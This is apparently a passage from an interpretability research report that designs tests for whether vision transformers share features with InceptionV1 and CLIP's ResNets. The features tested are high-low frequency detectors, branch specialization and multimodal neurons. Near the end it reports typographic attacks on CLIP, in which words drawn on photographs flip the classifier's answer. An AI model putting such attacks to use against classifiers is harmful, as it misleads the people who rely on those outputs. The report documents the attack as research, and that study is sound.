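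Attention can also take part in a calculation that sharpens differences. A head can give every patch equal weight, and its output matrix can reverse the sign of the average. Leaving out normalization, adding this to the residual stream gives

$$z_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j,$$

where $z_i$ is the vector for patch $i$ and $N$ is the number of patches. The result removes what the patches have in common and keeps what distinguishes them. Nothing in the architecture therefore prevents a ViT from comparing a patch's texture with that of its neighbours.

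Vision transformers and convolutional networks behave differently on filtered images. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), ViT-B did better than a ResNet when images contained only low frequencies and worse when they contained only high ones. Transformers with convolution-like operations or feature maps at several scales narrowed the gap. Similarly, in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (2024), Garity, Fel and colleagues compared over 150 models and reported that transformers seemed to use fewer high frequencies than convolutional networks of equal accuracy.

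Garity and colleagues measured the frequencies in heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction, not the frequencies in the images. A model that relied on fine fur all over a cat could produce a smooth heatmap and so count as using low frequencies. Their result and the filtering results also describe whole models, so a network could depend less on fine texture for its final answer and still have fifteen units that detect where fine texture stops.

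The training objective also complicates the comparison. *Exploring the Coordination of Frequency and Attention in Masked Image Modeling* (2022) cites evidence that models trained to fill in hidden patches use more high-frequency information than contrastive models, which learn to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. CLIP is a contrastive model, while DINOv2's training includes a task with hidden patches. If the detectors turned up in DINOv2 but not in CLIP, attention would be an unlikely explanation, because both models use it.

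This work is a reason to try coarser textures when testing a ViT, in case its high-low frequency detectors prefer lower frequencies than InceptionV1's do, but it is weak evidence that ViTs lack such detectors.

### Two-part cells in the mouse

Some neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see, partially match high-low frequency detectors. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) describe these neurons, which have two-part receptive fields, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons, then trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image.

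They used these networks to generate 20 images for each neuron, making the images as different from each other as possible while keeping the neuron's predicted response strong. They showed the images to the same mice and found that the neurons responded about 75% as strongly as they did to their single most exciting image. The images revealed receptive fields with two parts, one that responds to almost any piece of a preferred texture and one that responds strongly only to a particular pattern in a fixed position.

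Both parts contribute to neurons' responses in live animals. Images built from this two-part description produced 86% of the response to the original 20 images, compared with 31% for images built by treating the whole receptive field as texture. Removing the texture part from a neuron's best image cut the response to 33%, and removing the fixed part cut it to 74%.

About 77% of the neurons preferred higher frequencies in the texture part than in the fixed part, which links them to high-low frequency detectors. Ding, Tran and colleagues then took photographs of birds with hand-drawn outlines and replaced the bird and the background with stripes. Nearly all the neurons (99.1%) preferred an image with a boundary. The two sides of the best boundary differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. However, this experiment used the predictive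 networks, not live mice. Those networks are convolutional, so their predictions about boundaries may not be fully independent of the InceptionV1 finding.

Ding, Tran and colleagues write that the cells closely parallel high-low frequency detectors. Both the cells and the InceptionV1 neurons respond most strongly when the two sides have different frequencies, and both probably help find boundaries.

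The resemblance is weaker in other respects. InceptionV1's high-frequency factor responds to fine texture in general, not to one preferred texture as each mouse cell does. About a fifth of the mouse cells also preferred boundaries that differed only in orientation. The fifteen InceptionV1 neurons evenly cover the full circle of orientations, but no equivalent has been reported in mice.

One strength of the mouse study is that the researchers weren't looking for high-low frequency detectors. The two-part structure emerged from images they generated without assuming it. An earlier preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), also suggested in its abstract that universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems, but the published abstract omits this.

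The finding may not extend to other animals. *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025) points to evidence that complex features appear earlier in the visual pathway in mice than in primates. We also can't infer from these cells what to expect from a ViT, because neurons in this part of the cortex respond to a small area of the visual field, much like units in a convolutional network. Local processing could therefore explain the resemblance just as well as natural images could.

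### Stimuli for a ViT test

A test for ViT-B/16 can use the following images, each 224 pixels wide:

$$I(x) = 0.5 + m_\theta(x)\,T_{\text{fine}}(x) + \big(1-m_\theta(x)\big)\,T_{\text{coarse}}(x).$$

Here $T_{\text{fine}}$ and $T_{\text{coarse}}$ are random grey textures, each limited to a narrow range of frequencies. Both have zero mean and the same contrast. The mask $m_\theta$ changes gradually from 1 to 0 across a straight border, over about four pixels, and $\theta$ is the direction from the border towards the fine texture.

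The fine texture has a wavelength of 4 or 8 pixels, and the coarse texture's wavelength is two, four or eight times as long. The border turns through the full circle in 24 steps. It also takes eight positions relative to the center of a chosen patch, two pixels apart, so that together they span one patch width. With ten random samples of each combination, the set contains

$$2 \times 3 \times 24 \times 8 \times 10 = 11{,}520$$

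images. The researcher would use half of the samples to find candidate units and the other half to test them.

The position of the border can show how the network compares the two textures. When a vertical border runs through the middle of a patch, that patch contains both textures, and an MLP could detect the change without attention. When the border lies on a line of the patch grid, each patch contains only one texture, apart from the narrow blend, so the network has to compare patches through attention. InceptionV1 doesn't have this division. Its layer sizes imply that a neuron fed by the 3×3 convolution in mixed3a has a receptive field 43 pixels wide, or nearly three patches.

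### Controls for texture, edges and contrast

A unit can prefer fine texture on the left without being a high-low frequency detector. It might just detect fine texture and happen to read from the left. Images with the same kind of texture on both sides can distinguish these cases:

| Type of unit | Fine left, coarse right | Coarse left, fine right | Fine on both sides | Coarse on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
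| High-low frequency detector | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Fine-texture detector that reads from the left | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Texture boundary detector | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |

The InceptionV1 circuit explains the weak responses to matching textures. Fine texture on the left excites the detector through the high-frequency factor, but fine texture on the right inhibits it by about the same amount. The matching images should join two separate samples at the same border, so that any response to the join also appears in the controls.

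The direction score $D$ from the curve test also works here. A unit that fires for fine texture in only one direction has a $D$ near 1, and a boundary detector that responds equally to opposite directions has a $D$ near 0. The boundary detectors in mixed3b would therefore correctly fail this test.

The test needs a separate control for brightness, because a coarse texture can put a bright or dark blob right beside the border and create an ordinary edge. Across random samples, the bright side should fall on the left and right equally often, so an edge detector shouldn't consistently prefer one direction of texture change. The researcher should also present plain edges between two shades of grey.

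Contrast is a more serious problem because blurring a photograph lowers its contrast as well as removing its high frequencies. A unit that detects high contrast beside low contrast would therefore respond to many of the same photographs. One control is a border with the same texture on both sides but twice the contrast on one side. In a second set of images, the coarse side should have the higher contrast. On these images, a high-low frequency detector should keep its preferred direction, while a contrast detector should reverse.

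The bird photographs from the mouse study can help check whether the result holds in natural images, because each comes with an exact outline of the bird. The researcher can blur only the background, only the bird, both or neither, and then restore the original contrast. Along any stretch of the outline, a high-low frequency detector should respond to one of the two versions with only one side blurred, and much less to the other three. This test would also fill the main gap in the DINOv2 experiments.

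### A stand-in for the matrix factorization

A ViT has no fixed grid of weights to factorize, but a researcher can build a similar table from estimated effects. Suppose that $r_c$ is the response of candidate detector $c$ at patch $p$, and $u_n(p+\delta)$ is the activation of earlier feature $n$ at a patch displaced by $\delta$. The table's entries are

$$G_c(n,\delta) = \left\langle \frac{\partial r_c}{\partial u_n(p+\delta)} \right\rangle,$$

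where the brackets mean an average over many images. Each entry estimates how much the detector would change if the earlier feature became slightly more active at that position. The researcher then factorizes $G$ as the Distill researchers factorized the weights, with non-negative shares for the features and maps that can have either sign.

Unlike the edge scores in the residual replacement model, these entries keep each patch separate and leave out the difference between a feature's activation and its median. The table can therefore show the spatial arrangement and inhibition that a mirrored circuit needs.

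The researcher should apply the same kind of gradient correction that the residual replacement study used, and should include images with borders on the grid lines, where the circuit has to involve several patches. As a positive control, the researcher can apply the method to InceptionV1 and check that it recovers the known high-frequency and low-frequency factors.

A two-factor fit always produces two factors, so getting two proves nothing. They should explain much more of the table than two factors fitted to the table with its positions shuffled, and adding a third should explain little more. The features in one factor should respond to fine textures at any orientation, and those in the other to coarse ones. Detectors with different preferred directions should share the same two factors.

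The researcher can then test the circuit by presenting the detector's preferred border and artificially activating the high-frequency features on the coarse side. If the ViT works like InceptionV1, the detector's response should fall, even though the fine texture on the other side hasn't changed. A detector that responds only to fine texture on its preferred side would be unaffected.

### What would count as a positive result

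The fifteen mixed3a neurons should take the same test first, to set the standard. A ViT would have high-low frequency detectors if units in one layer matched those neurons on the held-out textures, kept their preferred directions across frequency ratios and border positions, passed the controls, and together covered all directions. As with curves, the search should include MLP neurons and SAE features, and far fewer units should pass in an untrained ViT. Finding the two factors as well would support the stronger claim that the networks share a circuit.

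The search should cover every layer, but high-low frequency detectors are most likely to be in the early ones. If the relationship that Raghu and colleagues found between ResNet and ViT depths holds here, a feature 30% of the way through a convolutional network would appear around the second of a ViT's twelve layers, close to where the curve features were.

Units that respond only when the border crosses the middle of a patch would be small texture-change detectors tied to the grid. If the ViT had texture boundary detectors but no units with a preferred direction, it might have learned to detect these boundaries without InceptionV1's intermediate step, since the later layers of InceptionV1 mostly discard the direction anyway. The researcher could test whether the direction is still available by training a probe to predict which side has the finer texture. If the probe succeeded, the information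 would be present even though no single unit carries it. If it failed at every layer of the ViT but succeeded on InceptionV1's mixed3a, that would be the first real evidence that a ViT lacks the feature.

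## Testing for branch specialization without built-in branches

Branch specialization is harder to retest than curve detectors or high-low frequency detectors because it concerns how a network arranges its units, not individual units. A ViT has no Inception branches, so the researcher has to choose which of its parts to compare with them.

### The original counts

The earliest known example of branch specialization comes from AlexNet. Its designers split the early layers into two halves to train the network on two graphics processors, and the halves exchanged no information until after the second layer. In the first layer, black-and-white edge filters formed in one half and low-frequency color detectors in the other.

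*Branch Specialization* reports the same kind of sorting in deeper layers of InceptionV1. All nine neurons in mixed3a that distinguish black and white from color are in its 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related features are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. These include the curve detectors and detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes.

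Suppose that training placed the nine color neurons at random. The first would have a 32 in 256 chance of landing in the 5×5 branch, the second would have a 31 in 255 chance, and so on:

$$\frac{32}{256}\times\frac{31}{255}\times\cdots\times\frac{24}{248} = \frac{\binom{32}{9}}{\binom{256}{9}} \approx 2.5\times10^{-9}.$$

That is about 2.5 in a billion. The same calculation for the 30 curve-related features gives about $1.7\times10^{-23}$.

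These figures slightly overstate the evidence, because the researchers calculated the probability only after noticing the pattern while browsing neurons. They would presumably have been just as interested in another branch or another type of neuron. The probability that all nine neurons share some branch is about 0.17%, since the 3×3 branch contains half of the layer. Sharing such a small branch is much less likely. The pooling branch also has 32 neurons, so allowing for either of these small branches doubles the probability to 5 in a billion. Allowing for nine Inception blocks and, say, 20 types of neuron raises it to about one in a million, which is still too low for hindsight to explain the result.

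Kernel size might explain why curve detectors are grouped in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. That branch has the largest convolution window in the block, and a wide window is useful for detecting a long curve. Voss and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent and contain fairly similar features, yet the 5×5 branch of mixed3a has no curve detectors and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has no color detectors. This is a good argument against kernel size as the only cause. But the two layers receive different inputs. Mixed3b can build on the early curve detectors in mixed3a, and a 5×5 window may be particularly useful for this.

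AlexNet is better evidence because its two halves have the same architecture. The split between color and black-and-white filters reappears when researchers retrain AlexNet, when they divide the early layers of other architectures in two, and when they train on Places instead of ImageNet. The most direct test for InceptionV1 would be to retrain it with the same kernel size in every branch.

*What Matters in Branch Specialization?* describes a small 2021 experiment that separates the two influences. The experiment used two-branch networks trained to output two properties of a striped pattern. In one version, the networks had a convolutional branch and a fully connected branch, and the properties were the stripes' angle and average color. In all ten training runs, the convolutional branch specialized in angle and the fully connected branch in color. Silencing the convolutional branch raised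 the error on angle as much as silencing both branches.

Another version used two identical convolutional branches, and the tasks were angle and size. The branches still specialized in all five runs, though sometimes both contributed to the angle task. The researchers had to name the branches after training, according to which one mattered more for size, because nothing in the architecture determined which branch would specialize in which task. So branches can specialize without different kernels, though different kernels can make it predictable which branch handles which task.

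### Why parallel parts divide the work

Voss and colleagues suggest a feedback loop. Each branch has at least two stages, and the later stage can only use what the earlier one provides. If the early stage happens to contain a few color features, more complex color features become useful in the later stage. This in turn makes it useful for the early stage to produce more color features.

Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, offer a more mathematical account for identical branches whose outputs the network adds together. If $v_k$ is the output of branch $k$, $\theta_k$ its weights, $f$ the sum of all the branches and $L$ the loss, then

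$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k} = \left(\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{dL}{df}.$$

The last factor depends on the error of the whole network, so it is the same for every branch. The other factor depends only on branch $k$. Suppose one branch starts out slightly more sensitive to striped animals. Training on images of them changes that branch the most. Once the network handles striped animals well, the shared error is close to zero, so the other branches learn little about them.

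In an experiment with 16 small ResNets as branches, some branches specialised in particular classes and others contributed almost nothing. Two branches specialised in the same classes, but one favoured close-ups of animals' heads and the other whole bodies. This setup is closer to a ViT than InceptionV1 is, because attention heads also have identical architectures and add their outputs together.

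The feedback loop doesn't explain why color and black and white separate so reliably. Voss and colleagues propose that this division already exists in networks without branches, and that branches only make it visible. To test this, they took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, and ignored their signs. They then applied a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the table of weights as a sum of simple patterns:

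$$|W| = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Each $u_k$ assigns a number to every neuron in one layer, each $v_k$ does the same for the other layer, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pattern. Neurons with similar numbers tend to connect to the same neurons in the other layer. The strongest pattern separated color from black and white, and the next seemed to separate high from low frequencies. Both patterns also appeared in a version trained on Places365.

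This suggested that a network with more than two branches would also sort its features by frequency. The researchers built a small network with four branches in the first layer, and its branches did differ in both color and frequency. This successful prediction is more persuasive than the decomposition alone, because a decomposition always has a strongest pattern. It would help to know how much stronger the color pattern is than the strongest pattern in a shuffled table of weights.

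A researcher can adapt the decomposition to a ViT by multiplying the output weights of the MLP neurons in one layer by the input weights of those in the next. The resulting table leaves out attention and normalization, and many of its entries may be interference weights that have no effect on real images. A clear split between color and black and white would still be informative, particularly if it disappeared when the researcher shuffled the table.

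### Later layers of InceptionV1

Voss and colleagues stopped at mixed4a, partly because later layers contain so many polysemantic neurons. Bozoukov used TopK SAEs to extend the search to mixed4e. Each SAE covered a whole layer, so it could also find features spread across several branches.

The 5×5 branches of mixed4b to mixed4e seemed to specialize in animals. Features in mixed4b often detected animals in a particular pose or facing a particular way, while those in mixed4d and mixed4e were more specific to species. Color features in mixed4d were concentrated in the 1×1 branch. In mixed4a, the 5×5 branch contained the complex shapes that Voss and colleagues described.

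The strength of this evidence depends on how one measures concentration. Bozoukov reports that the 5×5 branch accounts for about 0.4 of the "total norm" of one animal feature in mixed4c, and for between 0.4 and 0.6 of many animal features in mixed4d, but gives no formula. The branch has 64 of the 512 neurons in mixed4c. If the share is a ratio of squared lengths, it would be 0.125 on average for a random direction, so 0.4 is a strong concentration. If it is a ratio of lengths, it would be about $\sqrt{64/512} \approx 0.35$ for a random direction, so 0.4 is barely above chance.

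Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full classification of the features, so there is no count comparable to "nine out of nine". The training data may also favour animals, because ImageNet has many animal classes and the SAEs learned only from the ten strongest activation vectors in each image, to avoid spending computation on backgrounds. The study is a reasonable sign that specialization continues in later layers, but it covers only one trained network, so it can't show that the same specialization would return after retraining.

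### What could count as a branch in a ViT

There are at least three candidates, and none is a close match.

| Part of a ViT | How it differs from an Inception branch | Problem for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Every head has the same shape, moves information between patches and adds its output to a shared sum | A head's number in its layer has no meaning |
| Residual block | Later blocks can read what earlier blocks wrote | Ordinary differences between early and late layers can look like specialization |
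| Expert in a mixture model | A router chooses which experts process each input | Designers often train the router to spread the work, so some specialization is deliberate |

Attention heads are the best substitute for branches. Like Inception branches, the heads in one layer can't use one another's results until the layer has finished. A version of the feedback loop could also operate inside a head. For example, a head whose queries and keys often pick out colorful patches would benefit from learning values that copy color.

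Voss and colleagues saw residual blocks specialize mostly in very deep networks such as ResNet-152. They suspected that the exact depth of a block matters less in such networks, so blocks behave more like parallel branches. ViT-B/16 has only 24 blocks, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. Most of the models in this report have no experts to test, since the standard versions of ViT-B/16, CLIP and DINOv2 don't include them.

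Voss and colleagues predicted in 2021 that the residual stream would be unusually polysemantic. Raw units received lower ratings in the residual replacement study, and some of Prisma's SAEs needed hundreds of active features per patch. Both results fit the prediction, but neither study compared the residual stream with the layers of a branched network. Voss and colleagues also advised researchers to pay close attention to the units inside the blocks, and the 2026 work on MLP neurons in language models found interpretable units there.

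### The roles of attention heads

The best-known evidence that heads specialize comes from Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. CLIP's final image vector is a sum of contributions from its layers. Leaving out normalization, the direct contribution of one head is

$$c = P\sum_i \alpha_i\, W_{VO}\, z_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector for token $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight from the class token to token $i$, $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $P$ maps the result into the space that images share with captions. A head's contribution can therefore be compared directly with text.

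Gandelsman and colleagues' algorithm, TextSpan, starts with 3,498 short descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, it picks the description along which the head's contributions vary most across images, then removes that direction and picks again. They applied it to the 64 heads in the last four layers of a CLIP ViT-L, because replacing the direct contributions of all the earlier attention layers with their averages had little effect on accuracy.

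Many heads had a recognizable theme. One concerned shapes, and its top descriptions were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Others concerned colors, textures, animals, places or the number of objects. One concerned letters, which is relevant to how CLIP reads text in images. Image vectors reconstructed from 60 descriptions per head reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% for the original model.

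An intervention further supports these labels. The Waterbirds dataset shows land birds and water birds on both land and water backgrounds, and models often rely on the background to classify the bird. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of the location heads with their averages, accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same with ten random heads reached at most 57.7% in five attempts.

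The study has three main limits. It covers only direct effects on the output, so it leaves out early heads, whose layers would be the natural place to look for counterparts to mixed3a and mixed3b. Some heads had no clear theme. And after seeing the first results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of the patterns they had found, such as colors, which made it easier to give heads tidy labels.

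Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, measured how consistently TextSpan's descriptions of an attention head fit a single theme. They ran TextSpan on six CLIP ViTs, had ChatGPT name each head's theme, and counted the heads with at least three descriptions that matched the name.

| CLIP model | Training data | Heads with a consistent theme |
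|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 43.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 14.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 35.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 16.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 45.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 56.2% |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that heads in larger models are more consistent. This is clear for the LAION models, but the heads in OpenAI's large model are barely more consistent than those in its ViT-B/32. The two ViT-B/16 models also differ in consistency by a factor of two despite sharing an architecture. Having twelve heads per layer therefore doesn't guarantee well-defined roles, and the training data or recipe seems to matter a lot.

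Components have less distinct roles outside CLIP. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) studied several other models, including DINOv2 and the supervised ViT DeiT. These models have no text encoder, so the researchers trained linear maps from each head's and MLP's contribution into CLIP's space. They found no simple one-to-one match between components and features such as shape, color and texture. Many components carried the same feature, particularly in models trained on ImageNet. In two larger architectures, Swin and MaxViT, individual components responded only weakly to any feature, but together they could represent it well.

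Removing layers from the end gave similar results. Accuracy soon fell to zero in CLIP and DINOv2, but in the models trained on ImageNet it reached zero only after the researchers removed more than half of the layers. Those models apparently store useful information redundantly. The exact labels deserve some caution, though, because when the researchers checked DeiT's translated descriptions against others based on the model's own classes, only 18.5% matched exactly.

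These results make a "color head" look less like a color branch. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) explains that heads in the final pooling layer of CLIP's ResNets tend to have several roles because there are few of them compared with the number of concepts CLIP learns.

Heads can still be consistent in coarser ways. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes some heads that attend more to objects and others that attend more to backgrounds, consistently across all the images analysed. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) increases specialization by adding terms to DINOv2's training loss that make each head concentrate on a smaller part of the image while the heads together still cover a broad area. Ordinary DINOv2 training therefore leaves heads less specialized than they could be.

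### Specializing and specializing in the same way

All of this supports the claim that parallel parts of a ViT can specialize. Universality also requires them to specialize in the same way each time a network is trained. Two networks could both have highly specialized heads but divide the work differently. A consistent preference across images doesn't show universality either, because it describes only one trained network.

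A comparison between networks has to ignore the order of the heads. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proves that reordering the heads, along with the matching weights, leaves the attention computation unchanged. Head 3 in one network therefore need not correspond to head 3 in another. The paper matches heads by their weights before comparing two models, and *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) applies the same method to a collection of ViTs.

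*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence from ViTs. Murphy trained small ViTs with 36 heads and penalized them for every bit of information a head passed between patches. Under the strictest penalty, only one head in the main model remained active, and it seemed to tag patches in a repeated pattern. To test this, Murphy copied a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places in the image, and the head's output shifted further with more copies. Models trained from two other random seeds also had an active head that responded to repetition, and all three heads carried closely matching information.

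This is good evidence that one function can recur across seeds. But a network with a single active head has no division of labour, and the comparison across seeds covered only the strictest penalty. When Murphy relaxed the penalty, more heads became active, and few heads in a model with four active heads closely matched any in a model with fourteen.

Much larger comparisons have been done on language models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small architectures. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the most stable layer and about 0.70 in the least stable, which was near the middle. Training with weight decay, which discourages large weights, made heads more stable in deeper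 models with almost no effect on performance. The residual stream was more stable than the heads.

High stability doesn't necessarily mean that the same specialized heads form in each network. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers, the stable ones, tended to resemble the other heads in their own layer. If all the heads in a layer do much the same thing, each will have a close match in another network even though none is specialized.

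Even when a function does recur, it can appear in a different location. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous word or word fragment in small language models. These heads developed on a similar schedule across seeds, but their positions varied considerably.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) explains how this could happen. In its mathematical model, a single attention layer has to find the one token in a sequence that contains a signal, and the signal varies along several directions. At first, all the heads learn the average signal together. They separate after a delay that grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions, then learn the remaining directions one after another, starting with the one along which the signal varies most.

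The data determine the order in which the heads learn these directions, while the random starting weights influence which head learns which direction. This is roughly what we would expect if the same roles recur across training runs but in different heads. However, heads with the standard softmax each learned a mixture of directions, and extra heads could remain redundant. So even in this simple setting, identical data don't produce a distinct "color head" and "shape head". The model also has only one layer and no residual connections, and Sagitova and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work.

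### A test across seeds

A proper test could use ten supervised ViT-B/16 models that differ only in their random seeds. Each model has 144 heads, with 12 in each of its 12 layers.

The researcher first checks whether any heads specialize in the properties that mattered in InceptionV1. The images come in pairs that differ in one property, such as a photograph and its greyscale version, or a drawing with a curve and the same drawing with the curve straightened. A head's color score is the average change in its output when color is removed, divided by its average change across all types of pair.

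With 144 heads, some will have high scores by luck. If each had a 5% chance of passing, about seven would pass in a network with no specialists, and the chance of at least one would be over 99.9% if the heads were independent. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of heads:

$$\frac{0.05}{144} \approx 0.00035.$$

Untrained networks provide a better correction because they also show what the architecture does without learning. The researcher creates 1,000 ViTs with random weights, records the highest color score among the 144 heads of each, and requires a trained head to beat 95% of those maximum scores. This takes little computation because none of the 1,000 networks needs training. If the researcher tests five properties, each network has 720 scores, which should be put on a common scale before taking the maximum across all of them.

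The second stage tests whether the same specialists return. Let $s(h,g)$ be the similarity between the outputs of heads $h$ and $g$ on the same images, measured with centered kernel alignment. Its indifference to rotation is useful here, because networks with different seeds use different directions in the residual stream. For networks $A$ and $B$, the researcher calculates

$$R = \frac{1}{144}\sum_{h\in A}\Big[\max_{g\in B} s(h,g)\;-\;\max_{g\in A,\; g\neq h} s(h,g)\Big].$$

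The first term is a head's similarity to its best match in the other network, and the second is its similarity to its best match in its own network. Picking the best of many candidates inflates both terms by about the same amount, since the first has 144 candidates and the second has 143. The researcher should choose the matches using half of the images and calculate $R$ on the rest.

If all the heads are alike, both terms are high and $R$ is close to zero. If the heads specialize differently in each network, they have no good counterparts in $B$, and $R$ is close to zero or negative. $R$ is clearly positive only if heads differ from one another and have close counterparts in $B$. A head with a near-duplicate in its own network lowers $R$ even if its role reappears in $B$, so redundancy could hide a real effect. The researcher should therefore merge near-duplicates first, leaving the same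 number of groups in each network.

The independent samples are the networks, not the heads, and ten networks form five separate pairs. If $R$ were equally likely to be positive or negative, it would be positive for all five pairs about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Repeating the experiment without weight decay would show whether the result depends on the optimizer, as it did in language models.

AlexNet can serve as a positive control. When it is retrained several times, the color half of one copy should resemble the color half of another more than it resembles the black-and-white half of its own copy.

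A positive $R$ would not show what the recurring heads do. Many could attend to the patch on the left or to the whole image, which would be consistent specialization but of a different kind from InceptionV1's. The result would match the original finding more closely if the paired heads also passed the first stage for the same property, such as color, in every network.

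## Testing for multimodal neurons in CLIP vision transformers

Multimodal neurons form in the network's late layers, unlike curve detectors, which form in early ones. They respond to a subject, such as a person or a country, largely regardless of how it is depicted. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers reported in 2005 that some human neurons fired for one person, such as the actor Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or her written name. Goh and colleagues found similar neurons in CLIP.

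The name "multimodal neurons" can mislead, because these neurons receive only images. When Goh and colleagues write that a neuron responds to text, they mean text in a picture, not a caption.

### The neurons in CLIP's ResNets

Goh and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models. They found multimodal neurons in every model but focused on RN50x4, where neuron 244 is the Spider-Man neuron. As a contrast, they used the InceptionV1 person detector, which doesn't respond significantly to written words.

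They sorted the neurons into families. Person neurons respond to one public figure. The best-studied one fires for Donald Trump in photographs, caricatures and effigies, for his political slogans, and more weakly for people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Region neurons, which make up about 4% of the layer, respond to a place's name, buildings, clothing and wildlife, and to its position on an unlabelled world map. Emotion neurons respond to facial expressions, body language and words, so the happiness neuron fires for both smiles and the word "joy".

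Models differ in which subjects have their own neuron. All of them have a Trump neuron and an Australia neuron, but some have no UK neuron and seem to fold the UK into a Europe neuron. OpenAI's summary of the research adds that CLIP can often recognize photographs of San Francisco, although the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. The lack of a Spider-Man neuron in a ViT would therefore not be very informative, so a retest needs a long list of subjects.

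Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the layer to estimate how many were interpretable. For each neuron, they looked at optimized images, the dataset images that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as images. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, and could not interpret the remaining 6%. With only 50 neurons, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%.

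"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" studied a few neurons much more carefully, by sorting images blind, as was done for curve detectors. For the Trump neuron, this took about 650 images. Over 90% of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. This method shows what kinds of images produce a given activation, but not how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses.

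The evidence that a single neuron responds to photographs, drawings and words is less systematic. Goh and colleagues show examples of all three for neuron 244, but they don't report how often it responds to each. Any new test should therefore be run on RN50x4 before it is run on a ViT.

Written words can also override everything else in a picture. Goh and colleagues drew eight copies of a word on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the classifier's answer changed to the class they were aiming for:

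| Written text | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The words changed only 7–8% of the pixels. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. They found the piggy bank example by looking at the neurons. Neuron 1330 fires for both piggy banks and dollar signs.

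### Three properties that are easy to confuse

The Spider-Man neuron combines several properties that a ViT unit might have separately.

- Invariance to style means that a unit responds to a photograph of a spider and also to a drawing of one.
- Response to written words means that it fires for a picture of the word "spider" more than for pictures of other words.
- Alignment with caption meaning means that the unit pushes CLIP's final image vector towards the vector for a caption about spiders.

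A detector for thin legs around a round body would respond to photographs and drawings of spiders but not to the word "spider", while a detector for the letters "spid" would respond only to the word. A unit that fires only for photographs of spiders could still push the image vector towards the vector for the caption "a photo of a spider".

Goh and colleagues consider caption alignment the least interesting property because CLIP's training rewards it directly. It is also the easiest to measure in a ViT, since CLIP's text encoder can turn thousands of words into vectors for comparison. Much of the ViT evidence therefore concerns this property and is easy to mistake for evidence about the other two.

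A unit that fires for the word "spider" might be responding partly to its spelling. Some neurons in CLIP's ResNets respond to unrelated subjects with similar names, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The test should therefore include words that look like "spider" but mean something else.

### MLP neurons with abstract themes

The earliest evidence from ViTs comes from *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022), which optimized images to excite units in many ViTs, including CLIP's ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. The method produced clear images for MLP neurons but failed for the queries, keys and values in attention. This is a more encouraging result for feature visualization than the residual replacement study's.

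Ghiasi and colleagues describe neurons for morbidity and music in a CLIP ViT. The feature visualization of the morbidity neuron, in layer 10, resembles skulls and tombstones, and the ImageNet images that activate it most include bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. The music neuron's visualization shows a disco ball, and its top images include loudspeakers, a record player and a performer. The researchers report that ViTs trained only as classifiers lack such neurons and instead have neurons that detect single objects or common backgrounds.

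This is decent evidence that CLIP ViT neurons can group things by theme, since a record player and a disco ball look nothing alike. It doesn't establish that the neurons are multimodal, because Ghiasi and colleagues didn't test them with drawings or written words. For each neuron, they show seven of the ten ImageNet images that activated it most, and they don't say how common such neurons are. A useful first experiment would be to measure how these two neurons respond to pictures of the words "death" and "music".

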